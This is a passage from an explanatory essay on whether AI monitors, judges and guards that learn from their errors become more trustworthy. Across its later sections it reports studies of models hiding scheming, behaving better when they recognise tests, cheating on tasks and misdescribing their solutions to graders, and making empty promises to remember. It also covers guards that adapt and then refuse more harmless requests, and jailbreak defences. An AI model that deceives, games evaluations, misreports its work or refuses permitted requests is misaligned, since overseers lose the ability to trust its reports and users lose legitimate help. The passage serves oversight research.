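The participants judged a company, and they only read about the learning. Their position is still close to that of a customer whose AI reviewer has approved something disastrous. A vendor that advertises a "self-improving" reviewer may attract more customers, as the experiments by Reich and colleagues suggest, but it may also get more of the blame when the reviewer fails.

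### Apologies and broken promises

A system can respond to a mistake with words as well as with better work. Much of the research on this uses robots, which people can watch fail and apologise.

In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 students worked with a four-legged robot that delivered foam bricks in one task and counted them in another. In each task the robot first succeeded and then failed. After failing, it displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance.

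In the delivery task, the students' average trust on a 100-point scale fell from 76.5 to 57.0 after the failure and rose to 65.6 after the apology, a recovery of 44% of the loss. In the counting task they regained 38%. The study had no comparison group without an apology, so some of the recovery might have happened anyway. Ratings of the robot's friendliness and communication recovered most, while ratings of its competence recovered only partly. This seems reasonable, since an apology is not evidence that a robot will count bricks correctly next time.

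Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, did include a comparison. In their study, 54 people each solved six puzzles with a robot that failed during the second, fourth and sixth. The robot responded differently to each failure, in an order that varied from person to person. Once it carried on as if nothing had happened, once it said that something might have gone wrong and apologised for any trouble, and once it named its mistake, apologised and, where possible, put things right.

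When the robot failed to pick up a piece or put one in the wrong place, people trusted it more if it acknowledged the problem. The vague apology worked about as well as the accurate one, even though the accurate one came with a repair. When the robot merely froze for 15 seconds, its response made no detectable difference. The vague apology's effect is a little worrying for overseers, because a message such as "thanks, I'll keep that in mind" might reassure users even if the overseer has not identified what it did wrong.

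In a study by Tabatabaei and colleagues, some participants saw a robot fail the same way three times, while others saw three different failures. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups, even though the robot that repeated its mistake had plainly not learned from it. After the second failure, people even thought the repetitive robot was more intelligent than the one with varied failures. People may find predictable mistakes easier to tolerate. The evidence is weak, though, because only 18 people saw the repeated failure.

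Average trust fell from 6.7 to 5.7 out of 7 after the first failure and then roughly levelled off. Neither robot study establishes that apologies lose their effect as errors add up. Tabatabaei and colleagues gave each participant each response only once. The students in the study by Naderi and colleagues heard the apology twice, but the order of the two tasks varied, so the lower recovery in the counting task does not show that the second apology worked less well.

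A promise to do better carries a more obvious risk, because the system may fail again. Tabatabaei and colleagues describe two earlier robot experiments. In one, Karli and colleagues found that a promise to improve raised trust more than an explanation of the failure did. In the other, Nesset and colleagues found that when a robot made a promise and then failed again, trust fell further than when the robot had made no response.

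An overseer that announces it has learned from a mistake is making a similar promise, and it will probably break that promise even if it has improved. Suppose the imaginary reviewer used to miss 20% of one type of harmful command and now misses 10%. If it judges ten more of these commands independently, it has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of missing at least one. A user who notices that miss may conclude that the reviewer learned nothing, although its miss rate has halved. The same applies to false alarms. A developer would do better to say how much an update reduced errors than to suggest that it solved the problem.

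### Credit for catching a mistake

The systems in these experiments did their own tasks rather than checking anyone else's work. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI whose role is closer to an overseer's. In the experiment, 157 people played students planning their courses with a human adviser. In half of the versions, the adviser missed that the student had picked an invalid course. Some advisers then found the error themselves in a rule book, some asked an AI to check the plan, and others worked with an AI that monitored the conversation and flagged the error automatically. Every student ended up with a valid schedule.

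The mistake did no harm, but it still lowered trust in the adviser. Without an AI, average trust was 84.6 out of 100 for advisers who made no mistake and 63.9 for those who did. People's willingness to use the adviser again also fell, by about 2.0 points out of 7 without an AI and 0.6 points with automatic monitoring. The difference between these two drops was not statistically significant, though monitoring may have reduced the drop.

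People trusted the AI about equally whether it had caught a mistake or found nothing to correct. Kim and colleagues point out that their AI was always right, which gave people little basis for judging it. Only 109 participants had an AI to rate, so a small gain in trust could have gone undetected.

If these results carry over, an overseer's users would give it little credit for the harms it stops and would remember the false alarms they had to correct, so their trust might lag behind its improvement. However, Kim and colleagues studied an AI that checked a person, and people may assign credit differently when the overseer checks another AI. In another of their Fiat Chrysler studies, Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi found that after an algorithm's error, people thought better of the company if it promised more technological supervision rather than more human supervision. This suggests people can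 welcome machines that supervise machines, at least when they read about them in a company's announcement.

None of the experiments discussed here measured trust in an AI monitor or judge that learns from its own errors. Any conclusion about such overseers has to combine evidence about systems that learn in other roles with evidence about one overseer that does not learn.

### Why the experiments disagree

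Berger and colleagues found that people relied much more on an algorithm that improved, but Honeycutt and colleagues found that improvement did not raise trust. Their 2020 paper suggests that correcting errors makes them memorable. Fixing a box takes more time than agreeing with one, so people may remember the system's mistakes longer than its successes. None of these experiments tested this by asking participants what they remembered. Honeycutt and colleagues acknowledge that people might also have resented the extra work.

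In the 2026 paper, Honeycutt and colleagues add that the type of task may matter. Whether a photograph contains a face is a matter of fact, so people who correct the system are fixing its mistakes. Choosing the five words that best reveal a passage's subject is partly a matter of opinion, and may feel more like teaching. But the photograph and text experiments also differed in other ways, including whether the system gave reasons for its decisions, and the researchers say they did not directly control for subjectivity.

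Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi did vary how objective the task was, and their result suggests the opposite. They told 400 people that a university had wrongly rejected Asian-American applicants. When an algorithm was to blame, people judged the university more harshly if the error concerned the applicants' personalities than if it concerned their test scores. Reading about an error is not the same as correcting one, so the two findings could both be right. Berger's results are a bigger problem for this explanation, because the number of calls to a call centre is as objective as the number of faces in a photograph, and Berger's participants still relied more on the algorithm that improved.

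Another possibility is that people value improvement when they watch it but not when they have to correct the mistakes themselves. The 2020 experiment partly tests this, because some participants only marked answers as right or wrong. These participants trusted the system more than those who fixed its mistakes did, but there was no sign that improvement raised their trust either. Having to fix mistakes may therefore lower trust in general without explaining why improvement failed to raise it.

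The best explanation may be that the researchers asked different questions. Berger's participants had to decide how closely to follow the next forecast, with money at stake, so the algorithm's latest performance mattered most. Participants in the 2020 experiment rated a system they had finished using, and every version of it had made 18 errors in total. Milczarski and colleagues cite research by Soliman and Buehler that found a similar split in how people judge other people. Participants favoured improving candidates for jobs and promotions, but steady ones for scholarships and rewards. The tattoo pictures don't fit this explanation, because people preferred the steady performer even though they were making a hiring decision.

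None of these experiments included both questions about the same AI, so this explanation is also untested. If it is right, visible learning could make engineers more willing to let an overseer approve future actions even if it didn't raise the overseer's ratings in a satisfaction survey.

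## Is the appearance of learning good evidence of learning?

An overseer that makes fewer visible mistakes has often learned something, but it may not have become more trustworthy. The mistakes people find may differ from the ones they miss. A system can also say it will remember a correction without storing it, or behave better in a test than in actual use.

### Fewer mistakes, or fewer visible ones?

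Suppose a team finds that its AI reviewer made fewer mistakes this month than last month. The team can conclude that the reviewer is more trustworthy only if the mistakes the team counted are representative of all the reviewer's mistakes, this month's cases were as hard as last month's, and the improvement also holds on new cases.

The imaginary reviewer misses 40 of 200 harmful actions. Suppose 20 of the misses are of kinds the team later finds, such as deleted files, and 20 are of kinds it doesn't, such as leaked passwords that nobody traces back to the reviewer. The team corrects the misses it finds. The next month, the agents attempt another 200 harmful actions, and the team finds only 2 misses. The total number of misses that month also depends on how many stayed hidden.

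| | Misses that come to light | Misses that stay hidden | All misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| After, if hidden misses stay the same | 2 | 20 | 22 |
| After, if hidden misses double | 2 | 40 | 42 |

Suppose a team finds out about only half of an AI reviewer's misses, and the reviewer then cuts those visible misses by 90%. If the hidden misses stay the same, total misses fall by 45%, which is a worthwhile improvement. If the hidden misses double, the total rises by 5%, but the team has no way to notice because the visible record is the same in both cases.

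Hidden misses could rise for ordinary reasons. An overseer's memory has limited room, so new notes about deleted files might push out older notes about passwords. Users complain about false alarms as well as deleted files, so an update that responds to both kinds of complaint might make the overseer stricter about deletions and more lenient about everything else.

The visible record can improve even when the reviewer hasn't changed. If people trust the reviewer more, they might check less of its work and discover fewer of its misses, which would make their trust seem justified. For example, if they used to discover half of the 40 misses and now discover only one in twenty, the number they see falls from 20 to 2.

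Misses can also fall because the agent attempts fewer harmful actions. If a new version of the coding agent attempts 100 a month instead of 200, a reviewer that still misses 20% of them will miss 20 instead of 40. Luck can have a similar effect, because teams tend to update a reviewer after a bad month. Suppose visible misses average 20 a month but reach 28 in March. April's count will probably be closer to 20 even if the update does nothing, and if it returns to 20, the team will see a fall of about 29%.

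### A fix, a lesson or an apology

When a user corrects an overseer, the overseer may fix that one case, learn a lesson that covers similar cases, or change only its manner. These can be hard to tell apart in a short exchange. A reviewer that blocks the exact command it was corrected for allowing has fixed one case. It has learned a lesson only if it also blocks differently written commands that do the same damage. Ideally, it still allows harmless commands, such as those that delete temporary files.

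Some designers try to help a system draw general lessons from individual corrections by controlling what it stores. *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (2026) describes a memory in which a language model turns each piece of feedback into a general guideline. If a user complained that one answer was too wordy and neglected photography, the model might store a principle for later answers instead of the complaint. This makes a general lesson possible, but the model may still choose the wrong principle.

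An overseer may also apply a correction too broadly. *MindMemOS* (2026), which describes a memory system for AI agents, separates corrections that apply only to the current task from those that should last. A user who tells a reviewer to allow deletions during a clean-up probably doesn't want it to allow them forever. The opposite error is also common, because corrections people make in conversation are easily lost when the session ends.

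Apologies are a particularly poor guide to whether anything has changed. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya et al., 2026) tested 14 language models by challenging their answers to questions with remarks such as "That's completely false." The models apologised in 33% of 32,340 replies, but kept the original claim in 59% of those apologies. Keeping the claim may often have been right, because the researchers didn't limit their challenges to wrong answers. Still, a user could not infer from an apology that the model had changed its answer, let alone that it would answer differently next time.

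An AI's actions can contradict its apology. In the strategic games of *From Apology to Action* (2026), AI agents sometimes apologised to another agent, paid it compensation, and then failed to cooperate again.

People respond well to apologies. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) found that ChatGPT's apologies were the strongest positive predictor of whether students stayed engaged, though the apologies may not have been the cause. *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab and Richards, 2025) found that people generally preferred chatbot apologies that explained the error. That preference seems sensible, since a person who can explain a mistake has usually understood it, but a language model's explanation is much weaker evidence of understanding.

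Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The youngest had written the most formal answer, and several models attributed it to an adult. Lee then told the models the correct matches and asked them to explain their choices. DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical. It mentioned stereotyping in 68 of its 114 explanations and opened 108 of them by thanking the user. But when the models were shown the answers without any background, it was the least accurate (23%, where guessing would give 33%) and the most confident (88% on average).

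The number of mistakes each model made doesn't fully explain how often it acknowledged stereotyping, since GPT-4o was almost as inaccurate as DeepSeek but mentioned it in only 2 of 114 explanations. Lee used only three texts, and each session started afresh, so DeepSeek had no chance to apply what it had written and the experiment doesn't show that it failed to learn. The results do show that a system with poor judgement can explain a mistake fluently. Matching texts to writers is also closer to an overseer's work than forecasting calls is.

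### Promises to remember

A promise such as "I'll remember next time" is a claim about how the system works that users can rarely check. *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (2025) explains that a chatbot can change its style when a user asks, but cannot use the conversation to change its own weights, so the change disappears when the chat ends. Products with a separate memory can keep the change for longer if the system saves a record of it.

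*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models promise things they cannot do. The researchers wrote or collected 293 requests, such as a reminder to pay rent or "Remember that I'm allergic to shellfish for next time," and gave them to four small models that anyone can download. When the models had no tools and no information about their own limits, 45.9% of their replies promised something the model could not do or claimed it had done something it had not.

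GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model, did this in only 4.4% of its replies. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-6.1 Sol also labelled all the replies, including its own, and only 50 of the 293 requests were about remembering something for a later conversation. Even so, the gap is so large that better models very probably make fewer empty promises.

Even when models had the tool they needed to keep a promise, every model, including GPT-6.1 Sol, sometimes made the promise without using the tool. An overseer that can save corrections to memory could likewise thank a user for a correction and store nothing. Its developer could find out by checking whether each such reply came with a new memory entry, but the user would see only the thanks.

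Sometimes the developer doesn't know either. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) describe Lita, a companion chatbot they built and tried out with nine colleagues for about a month. Lita stored facts about its users, observations about their habits, and notes about how it had changed. When a new observation resembled an old one, the software was supposed to merge the two and give the result more weight.

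This never happened because the software compared entries by counting the words they shared, and it found words by looking for spaces. The entries were in Japanese, which doesn't put spaces between words, so no two entries ever matched. Lita wrote 586 observations and notes without strengthening any of them. It also discarded almost three quarters of its observations about users, and it tended to keep a smaller share of those about people who talked to it more. Ikeda and Ishikawa found the fault in an audit about four months after the trial.

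Lita's users were only partly misled. Only one of the nine agreed that Lita felt itself changing through its conversations. They rated its recall of earlier conversations above the midpoint of the scale, and the part of its memory that stored facts did work. But they gave its understanding of their interests a middling rating, even though the part responsible for that was broken. Ikeda and Ishikawa suggest that when users saw Lita remember some things, they also gave it credit for the parts they couldn't see. This is plausible, but a study of nine anonymous users can't establish it.

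Users often misunderstand what a chatbot remembers. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) found people referring to earlier conversations as if the chatbot could look them up. One user asked the chatbot to repeat an earlier instruction, and it replied that it kept nothing between interactions. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), some participants believed memory lasted only for a single chat, others thought it became part of the model's training data, and many said they didn't know how it worked.

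Users who overestimate a system's memory may rely on a correction that it has lost, while those who underestimate it may not realise that an offhand remark has become a lasting rule. The people who relied more on an algorithm because it was labelled as "learning" had no better way to know what it retained. Watching a system's work doesn't always help either, since some participants saw steady accuracy as improvement.

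### Correcting mistakes without feedback

An overseer might be able to find its own mistakes, including those no user reports, but the early evidence was discouraging. According to *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that language models often failed to improve their reasoning when asked to correct it without outside feedback. In 2024, Kamoi and colleagues argued that much of the literature had overstated the benefits of self-correction.

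Stav and colleagues found that the answer now depends on the task. They asked five models to answer questions and then reconsider their answers, without telling them whether they were right. Some questions were logic puzzles in which the model had to label each of many statements true or false so that a set of conditions all held. Such puzzles are hard to solve, but a proposed solution is easy to check. On these puzzles, reconsidering removed about 66% of the models' errors and almost never changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

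The gains were smaller on other reasoning problems and on expert-level questions, where the models also changed more of their correct answers to wrong ones. On one set of multiple-choice problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected about 13 wrong answers in every 100 questions but also changed about 13 right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy went from 35.0% to 34.5%. Someone who saw only the corrections would have thought it was correcting itself well.

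*On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) offers more favourable evidence. It found that self-correction consistently led to stable performance across various tasks and models, because the models became less uncertain. Stability is useful in an overseer, but a model can also become certain of a wrong answer.

None of these experiments involved overseers, whose work includes both kinds of question. An overseer can fairly easily check whether a command deletes files outside the project folder, but it often can't easily tell whether the user meant to permit the deletion. If it reconsiders that verdict, it may have no new information. Self-correction also improves only the current answer, so an overseer that doesn't store what it found will have to find the same mistake again if it recurs.

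### Better behaviour in tests

A formal test avoids many of these problems, because the testers know the right answers and can count every miss. But language models can sometimes recognise a test, and they may behave better when they do.

The best-known example comes from *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), which reports research by OpenAI and Apollo Research. Scheming means pretending to share people's goals while secretly pursuing others. The researchers measured only how often a model deliberately withheld or distorted information that mattered to its task. They then trained two OpenAI models to read a set of principles against deception and reason about them before acting.

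The training appeared to work well. In new situations that different researchers had built, the rate of such covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in the model o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, so the models had not just memorised the right behaviour for their training cases. But in a separate test on conversations that resembled ordinary use, the training reduced deception only from 31.4% to 14.2%. The two tests used different methods, so the difference between their results is hard to interpret.

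Test recognition may explain part of the improvement. After the training, the models more often showed in their written reasoning that they suspected a test. Covert actions became more common when the researchers edited this suspicion out of the reasoning, and less common when they added it. OpenAI also points out that a model that has learned to hide its scheming better looks the same from the outside as one that has stopped scheming.

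Models can pick up this habit without any training in good behaviour. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) examines an early stage of o3's training that was meant only to make the model more capable. Over that stage, the share of safety tests in which the model's reasoning mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%.

A model may notice that it is being tested and never mention it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a comparison of two Anthropic models by the UK's AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, the newer model identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for the older one. But the newer model brought up the subject unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for the older one.

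Results from November 2026 suggest that the problem is growing. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The same line reduced cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative, and this result comes from a single task. peralice also reports that some of the cheating first looked like errors by the automatic graders, because Fable 5.2 had misdescribed its own solutions.

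Anthropic found signs in 43% of audit transcripts that its Claude Mythos 5.2 model's awareness of being tested had influenced a choice it made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company published little about how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

Being tested could make a model behave better or worse than it does in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being tested had no significant effect. Telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, and giving it a false purpose changed them just as clearly in the opposite direction.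 A test can therefore make a model look less safe than it is if the model misunderstands what the testers want.

These experiments studied models that were doing tasks, not checking the work of others, so they don't provide an error rate for overseers. But a simple calculation shows how recognising tests could distort an overseer's record. Suppose the imaginary reviewer still misses 20% of harmful actions in real use and in tests it doesn't recognise, but only 4% in tests it does recognise. If it recognises half of the test cases, its measured miss rate will be 12%. If an update taught it to recognise all of them and changed nothing else, the measured rate would fall to 4%, but the rate in real use would stay at 20%.

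### Why visible learning still counts

Visible improvement is still useful. When the reviewer's visible misses fall from 20 to 2 and its hidden misses stay the same, users suffer 18 fewer harms. Visible improvement is also some evidence about the hidden misses, and a rough calculation shows how much.

Suppose that half of all updates to a reviewer really reduce its total misses. Suppose also that visible misses fall after 90% of the updates that work and after 45% of those that don't, because of luck, narrow fixes or less checking. (These figures are invented.) If *p* is the chance that an update works before anyone sees the result, and *a* and *b* are the chances of seeing a fall when it does and doesn't work, the chance that it worked once people have seen a fall is

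*pa* ÷ (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

This comes to 67%, so the fall in visible misses should make the team only somewhat more confident that the update worked. If visible misses don't fall, the chance that it worked drops to about 15%. On these assumptions, the team learns more from seeing no improvement than from seeing some.

A good record on held-out cases is much stronger evidence of learning. If only 5% of useless updates would pass such a test, and 90% of useful ones would, passing raises the chance that an update is useful from 50% to about 95%. Apollo Research's test of auto mode on attacks that Anthropic had never seen is therefore much stronger evidence than a month without complaints. The 5% figure assumes that the overseer can't recognise the test.

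Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method that starts from real conversations, with identifying details removed, to estimate how a new model would behave after release. OpenAI reports that after incidents with a long-running agent, it turned the failures into tests, and that better results on these tests led to safer behaviour in use. This is direct evidence that measured improvement can be real, but it comes from the company that built the model. Outsiders would find it hard to check because, as OpenAI acknowledges, developers usually can't share private conversations with independent researchers.

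A lack of improvement is also evidence. If users report month after month that the overseer approves the same kind of harmful action, either their corrections aren't reaching the system or it can't use them. The explanation may be innocent, since an overseer may be frozen until its next release, and one that was excellent from the start has little room to improve. But a known mistake becomes more dangerous the longer it lasts, because anyone who discovers that the overseer approves a certain harmful command can use that command again.

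## Do overseers that learn from their errors get better at overseeing?

Overseers that learn from their errors usually get better at catching the kinds of harm they learn about, especially kinds they were bad at catching before. But learning has also made some overseers refuse more harmless requests, and it badly damaged one judge's ability to assess safety, which its new training cases did not cover. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on judges and guards, so it applies to overseers more directly than research on forecasting tools does.

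### Guards that learn from a few examples

People keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. Some strong defences have failed within hours of release. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed guards that recover quickly after a failure, because nobody knew how to build one that never fails.

In their experiment, the researchers gave a guard one or a few successful jailbreaks of each of six types. They then had a language model write up to 1,000 imitations of each type, and compared five ways of using these to improve the guard. Retraining it on the imitations together with harmless requests worked best. With only one example of each type, this cut the success rate of similar jailbreaks by a factor of more than 240, and of unfamiliar variants by a factor of more than 15.

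Without the imitations, jailbreaks succeeded about 12% of the time against the retrained guard, compared with 1.3% when it had the full set. Another method, which turned the examples into text patterns to block, did well on similar jailbreaks but noticeably worse on the variants. This suggests that it had mostly fixed individual cases.

All five methods increased refusals of harmless requests, though only slightly for the retrained guard. The guard's true increase may be larger, because Peng and colleagues tested it on harmless requests from the same collection they had used to train it.

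They also warn that learning quickly is not enough when a single failure can do great harm. An overseer that learns from its misses has to miss something first, and for a reviewer of coding agents, that could be a command that deletes a company's database.

Later guards automate more of the process. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guard that looks for inputs unlike its training data and retrains on them. The guard typically needed two updates to block every attack of a new type. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a guard that builds and refines its own store of knowledge about attacks, and reports that the guard detected 93.9% of attacks from more than ten families.

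### A judge that retrains on verified verdicts

The VERA method of Xu and colleagues updates a judge in batches and tries to preserve what it already knows. The judge compares two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. Each update has five steps:

1. A batch of cases arrives with verified verdicts, and the current judge gives its own verdict on each case.
2. Software estimates how reliable each of the judge's verdicts is. It looks at the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes just before answering, and checks whether they look more like those behind past correct verdicts or past incorrect ones.
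3. Training corrects the wrong verdicts, with larger corrections for those that looked unreliable.
4. A penalty keeps the new version close to the previous one. The penalty is ten times weaker on new cases that the judge got wrong, where it needs to change.
5. Training also replays a selection of old cases. After each update, the software adds cases where its reliability estimate was furthest from the truth, such as wrong verdicts that looked reliable.

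In the third step, the software ranks each verdict's reliability from 0 to 1 compared with other verdicts of the same kind in the batch. If *q* is this rank, the size of the extra correction is proportional to

1 + 4(1 − *q*)².

The least reliable-looking mistake therefore gets a correction five times as large as the most reliable-looking one. Confident mistakes are arguably more worrying, yet they get smaller corrections. If the judge still gets such a case wrong after the update, the replay step will tend to bring it back in later rounds.

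Xu and colleagues trained judges of two sizes, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters, on almost 100,000 pairs of answers. They then updated the judges five times with 31,340 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbot answers is better. The table below shows how the larger judge's accuracy changed. The first four rows are the main benchmarks, which supplied no cases for the updates, and the last is a separate safety check.

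| Benchmark | What the judge has to do | Before the updates | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | Find the answer that follows the instructions, despite misleading cues | 54.95% | 70.18% |
| MT-Bench-HJ | Agree with human preferences | 64.10% | 67.73% |
| JudgeBench | Find the objectively correct answer | 60.20% | 62.08% |
| Auto-J | Agree with human preferences, whichever answer comes first | 60.69% | 62.54% |
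| RewardBench 2, safety questions | Choose the best of four answers | 81.09% | 57.29% |

A standard training method using votes from the same website raised the LLMBar score only to 57.05%, so access to the votes doesn't explain most of the gain. The smaller judge also improved on all four main benchmarks, though its gain on JudgeBench was smaller than the variation between training runs.

The loss on safety questions was larger than any of the gains. The smaller judge did even worse on these questions, falling from 81.43% to 50.36%. But both judges improved in RewardBench 2's other five categories, and the larger judge's average over all six rose slightly, from 67.06% to 67.35%. Anyone tracking only that average would have thought the judge was still improving.

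The damage was especially clear when the best answer was a refusal. Neither the original training nor the updates specifically targeted safety, so the replayed cases probably gave the judge little practice at judging safety. If a developer used such a judge to reward another model during training, that model could learn to answer requests it should refuse.

Xu and colleagues repaired most of the damage by briefly training the judges on 900 examples from RewardBench 2. On safety questions set aside for testing, the larger judge's accuracy rose from 54.0% to 78.6%, and even randomly chosen examples raised it to 72.1%. The repair lowered scores on MT-Bench-HJ by 2.0 points, about half of what the updates had gained there. The repair was possible only because someone had tested safety separately and noticed the loss.

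### Is updating better than leaving a judge alone?

Xu and colleagues also compared updated judges with a frozen one on a private auditing task, in which people had verified whether each case was critical. Feedback arrived in four batches. On later cases, the smaller judge caught 65.7% of the critical ones when frozen and 72.7% when updated. The share of its alarms that were justified, calculated from the published scores, was also higher when it was updated, at about 61% compared with 53%. Performance on older cases stayed about the same.

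Simpler ways of updating the judge did worse. Ordinary retraining on each batch reduced the share of critical cases it caught to 57.6%. The researchers tried three simpler methods on judges of both sizes, and in all six comparisons the updated judge caught fewer critical cases than the frozen one. It also made a smaller proportion of false alarms, but for many overseers that would not make up for the missed cases.

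Much of the improvement came from replaying old cases. Without replay, the smaller VERA judge caught 61.6% of the later critical cases, fewer than the frozen judge. Replaying random old cases raised this to 69.7%, and replaying cases that VERA selected raised it to 72.7%. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit of replay by choosing old cases at random.

Each result comes from a single training run and a small test. The percentages all match whole numbers out of 99, so the test probably contained 99 critical cases, which would mean the updated judge caught about seven more of them than the frozen one. Some of that difference could be luck.

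### A guard that learns from notes

Choi and colleagues' guard, Membrane, learns through a memory. Each entry pairs conditions for blocking a request with conditions for allowing a similar but harmless one. With such an entry, the imaginary reviewer of coding agents might block commands that delete a user's documents but allow commands that delete only temporary files.

When a request arrives, the software finds similar entries. A language model discards those that don't apply, and the guard reads the rest before it decides. Entries describe an attack's method more than its topic, so one entry can cover requests on many topics.

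Choi and colleagues combine the guard's two kinds of error into a score called F1. If *a* is the share of harmful requests the guard blocks and *b* is the share of harmless requests it allows, then

F1 = 2*ab* ÷ (*a* + *b*).

A guard that either blocks everything or allows everything scores 0%. The imaginary reviewer blocks 80% of harmful actions and allows 99.6% of harmless ones, so it scores about 89%. F1 scores from different papers may not be comparable, because many other papers define *b* as the share of blocks that were justified. That share is also 80% for the reviewer, so its F1 would fall to 80% under that definition.

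The most informative test imitated live use. Choi and colleagues prepared the guard on five types of attack, then gave it a stream of requests containing a new, sixth type and an equal number of harmless requests. The guard had to judge each request before it could learn from it, and no request appeared twice. The researchers repeated this for six types of attack on each of two benchmarks, one for chat models and one for agents, making 12 streams in all. They compared the guard's score near the end of each stream with the score of an identical guard whose memory they had frozen.

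Learning clearly improved the score on 11 of the 12 streams and made almost no difference on the other. The largest gains were 13.4 points for chat models (from 69.0% to 82.4%) and 32.2 points for agents (from 41.0% to 73.2%). Each was on the attack that the frozen guard handled worst in its group.

VERA also gained most on the benchmark where the larger judge had started lowest. Jwa, Ahn and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Becoming Experienced Judges*, which tested judges that revise their own instructions while they work. On a benchmark of answers to questions about images, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 47.3% to 70.3%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose only from 75.4% to 76.8%.

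Weak overseers have more mistakes to correct, so it is unsurprising that they improve most. People could therefore easily give too much credit for visible learning. Of these two judges, Claude visibly learned far more, but it was still less accurate after learning than Gemini had been before. The guard that gained 32.2 points still let through 34.5% of harmful tasks.

### The cost of adapting

Membrane's false refusals rose on 11 of the 12 streams. The average rate rose slightly for chat models, from about 3% to 5%. For agents, it rose from about 6% to 14%, while the share of harmful tasks that got through fell from about 44% to 20%.

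This is a large improvement in F1 because F1 gives equal weight to the two error rates. In real use, however, harmless actions greatly outnumber harmful ones. If the imaginary reviewer had these error rates, its misses among 200 harmful actions would fall from about 87 to 40, but its false alarms among 9,800 harmless actions would rise from about 620 to 1,350. That is about 15 more false alarms for each extra harm stopped. The true ratio would probably be lower, because the benchmark pairs each harmful task with a similar harmless one, and most ordinary actions look less suspicious than those. A company might reasonably accept the extra false alarms to prevent the deletion of a database, but not to prevent minor harms.

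Choi and colleagues argue that learning moved an overly permissive guard towards a better balance. The guard had seen very few examples before each stream, and its false refusals ended up close to those of a better-prepared guard. I think this is partly right, because memory can also reduce false refusals. On two outside collections of harmless requests that look dangerous, adding a well-prepared memory cut refusals from 16.0% to 9.1% on one and from 56.9% to 33.5% on the other.

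Pairing harmful examples with harmless ones seems to keep false refusals down. When Choi and colleagues removed the pairing from the learning process, false refusals rose from 3.5% to 15.3% for chat models and from 6.3% to 26.2% for agents.

They also fine-tuned a guard's weights on the same examples used to prepare the memory. On new types of attack against chat models, the fine-tuned guard missed only about 1% of harmful requests, compared with about 13% for the guard with a learning memory. But it refused 17.5% to 20.4% of harmless requests, compared with 3.6% to 5.4% for the guard with memory. On the harder outside collection, it refused 94.1%. Fine-tuning had made the guard more likely to refuse any request, without making it much better at recognising the new attacks. The comparison somewhat favours memory, though, because the fine-tuned guard stayed frozen during the streams while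 the memory kept learning.

*Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar drawback in a system that protects an agent through the agent's own instructions. After each task, a judge reads the agent's full record. If the judge finds harm, a language model writes a policy that describes what to check for and how to respond. The software then adds relevant policies to the agent's instructions for later tasks. The results apply only partly to overseers, because the agent learns to police itself while the judge stays the same.

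The policies worked well against attackers who kept changing their approach. In one test, such attackers succeeded 50% of the time against an undefended agent, 35.2% against one with the best rival defence, and 7.8% against one with the policies.

In another test, most of the protection came from what the system learned in its first 100 cases. Attacks succeeded 23.4% of the time without a defence, 13.4% when Le and colleagues stopped the system from learning after those cases, and 9.4% when they let it continue. A developer could therefore get much of the benefit by letting a system learn for a while, testing it and then freezing it.

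Freezing the library also limited the drop in the agent's score on harmless tasks. A frozen library of just 14 policies raised the agent's refusals of these tasks from 0% to 5.1% and lowered its score from 66.9% to 64.7%. When the system kept learning during the tasks, the score fell further, to 63.1%. Some of the tasks involved steps that looked harmful on their own, so the judge wrongly reported harm, and the system learned policies from these false reports that blocked similar harmless tasks.

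### Can developers avoid these losses?

The best evidence that developers can avoid most of these losses comes from a guard in commercial use. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Sangfor updated its guard six times between April and June 2026, each time in response to a threat it had missed.

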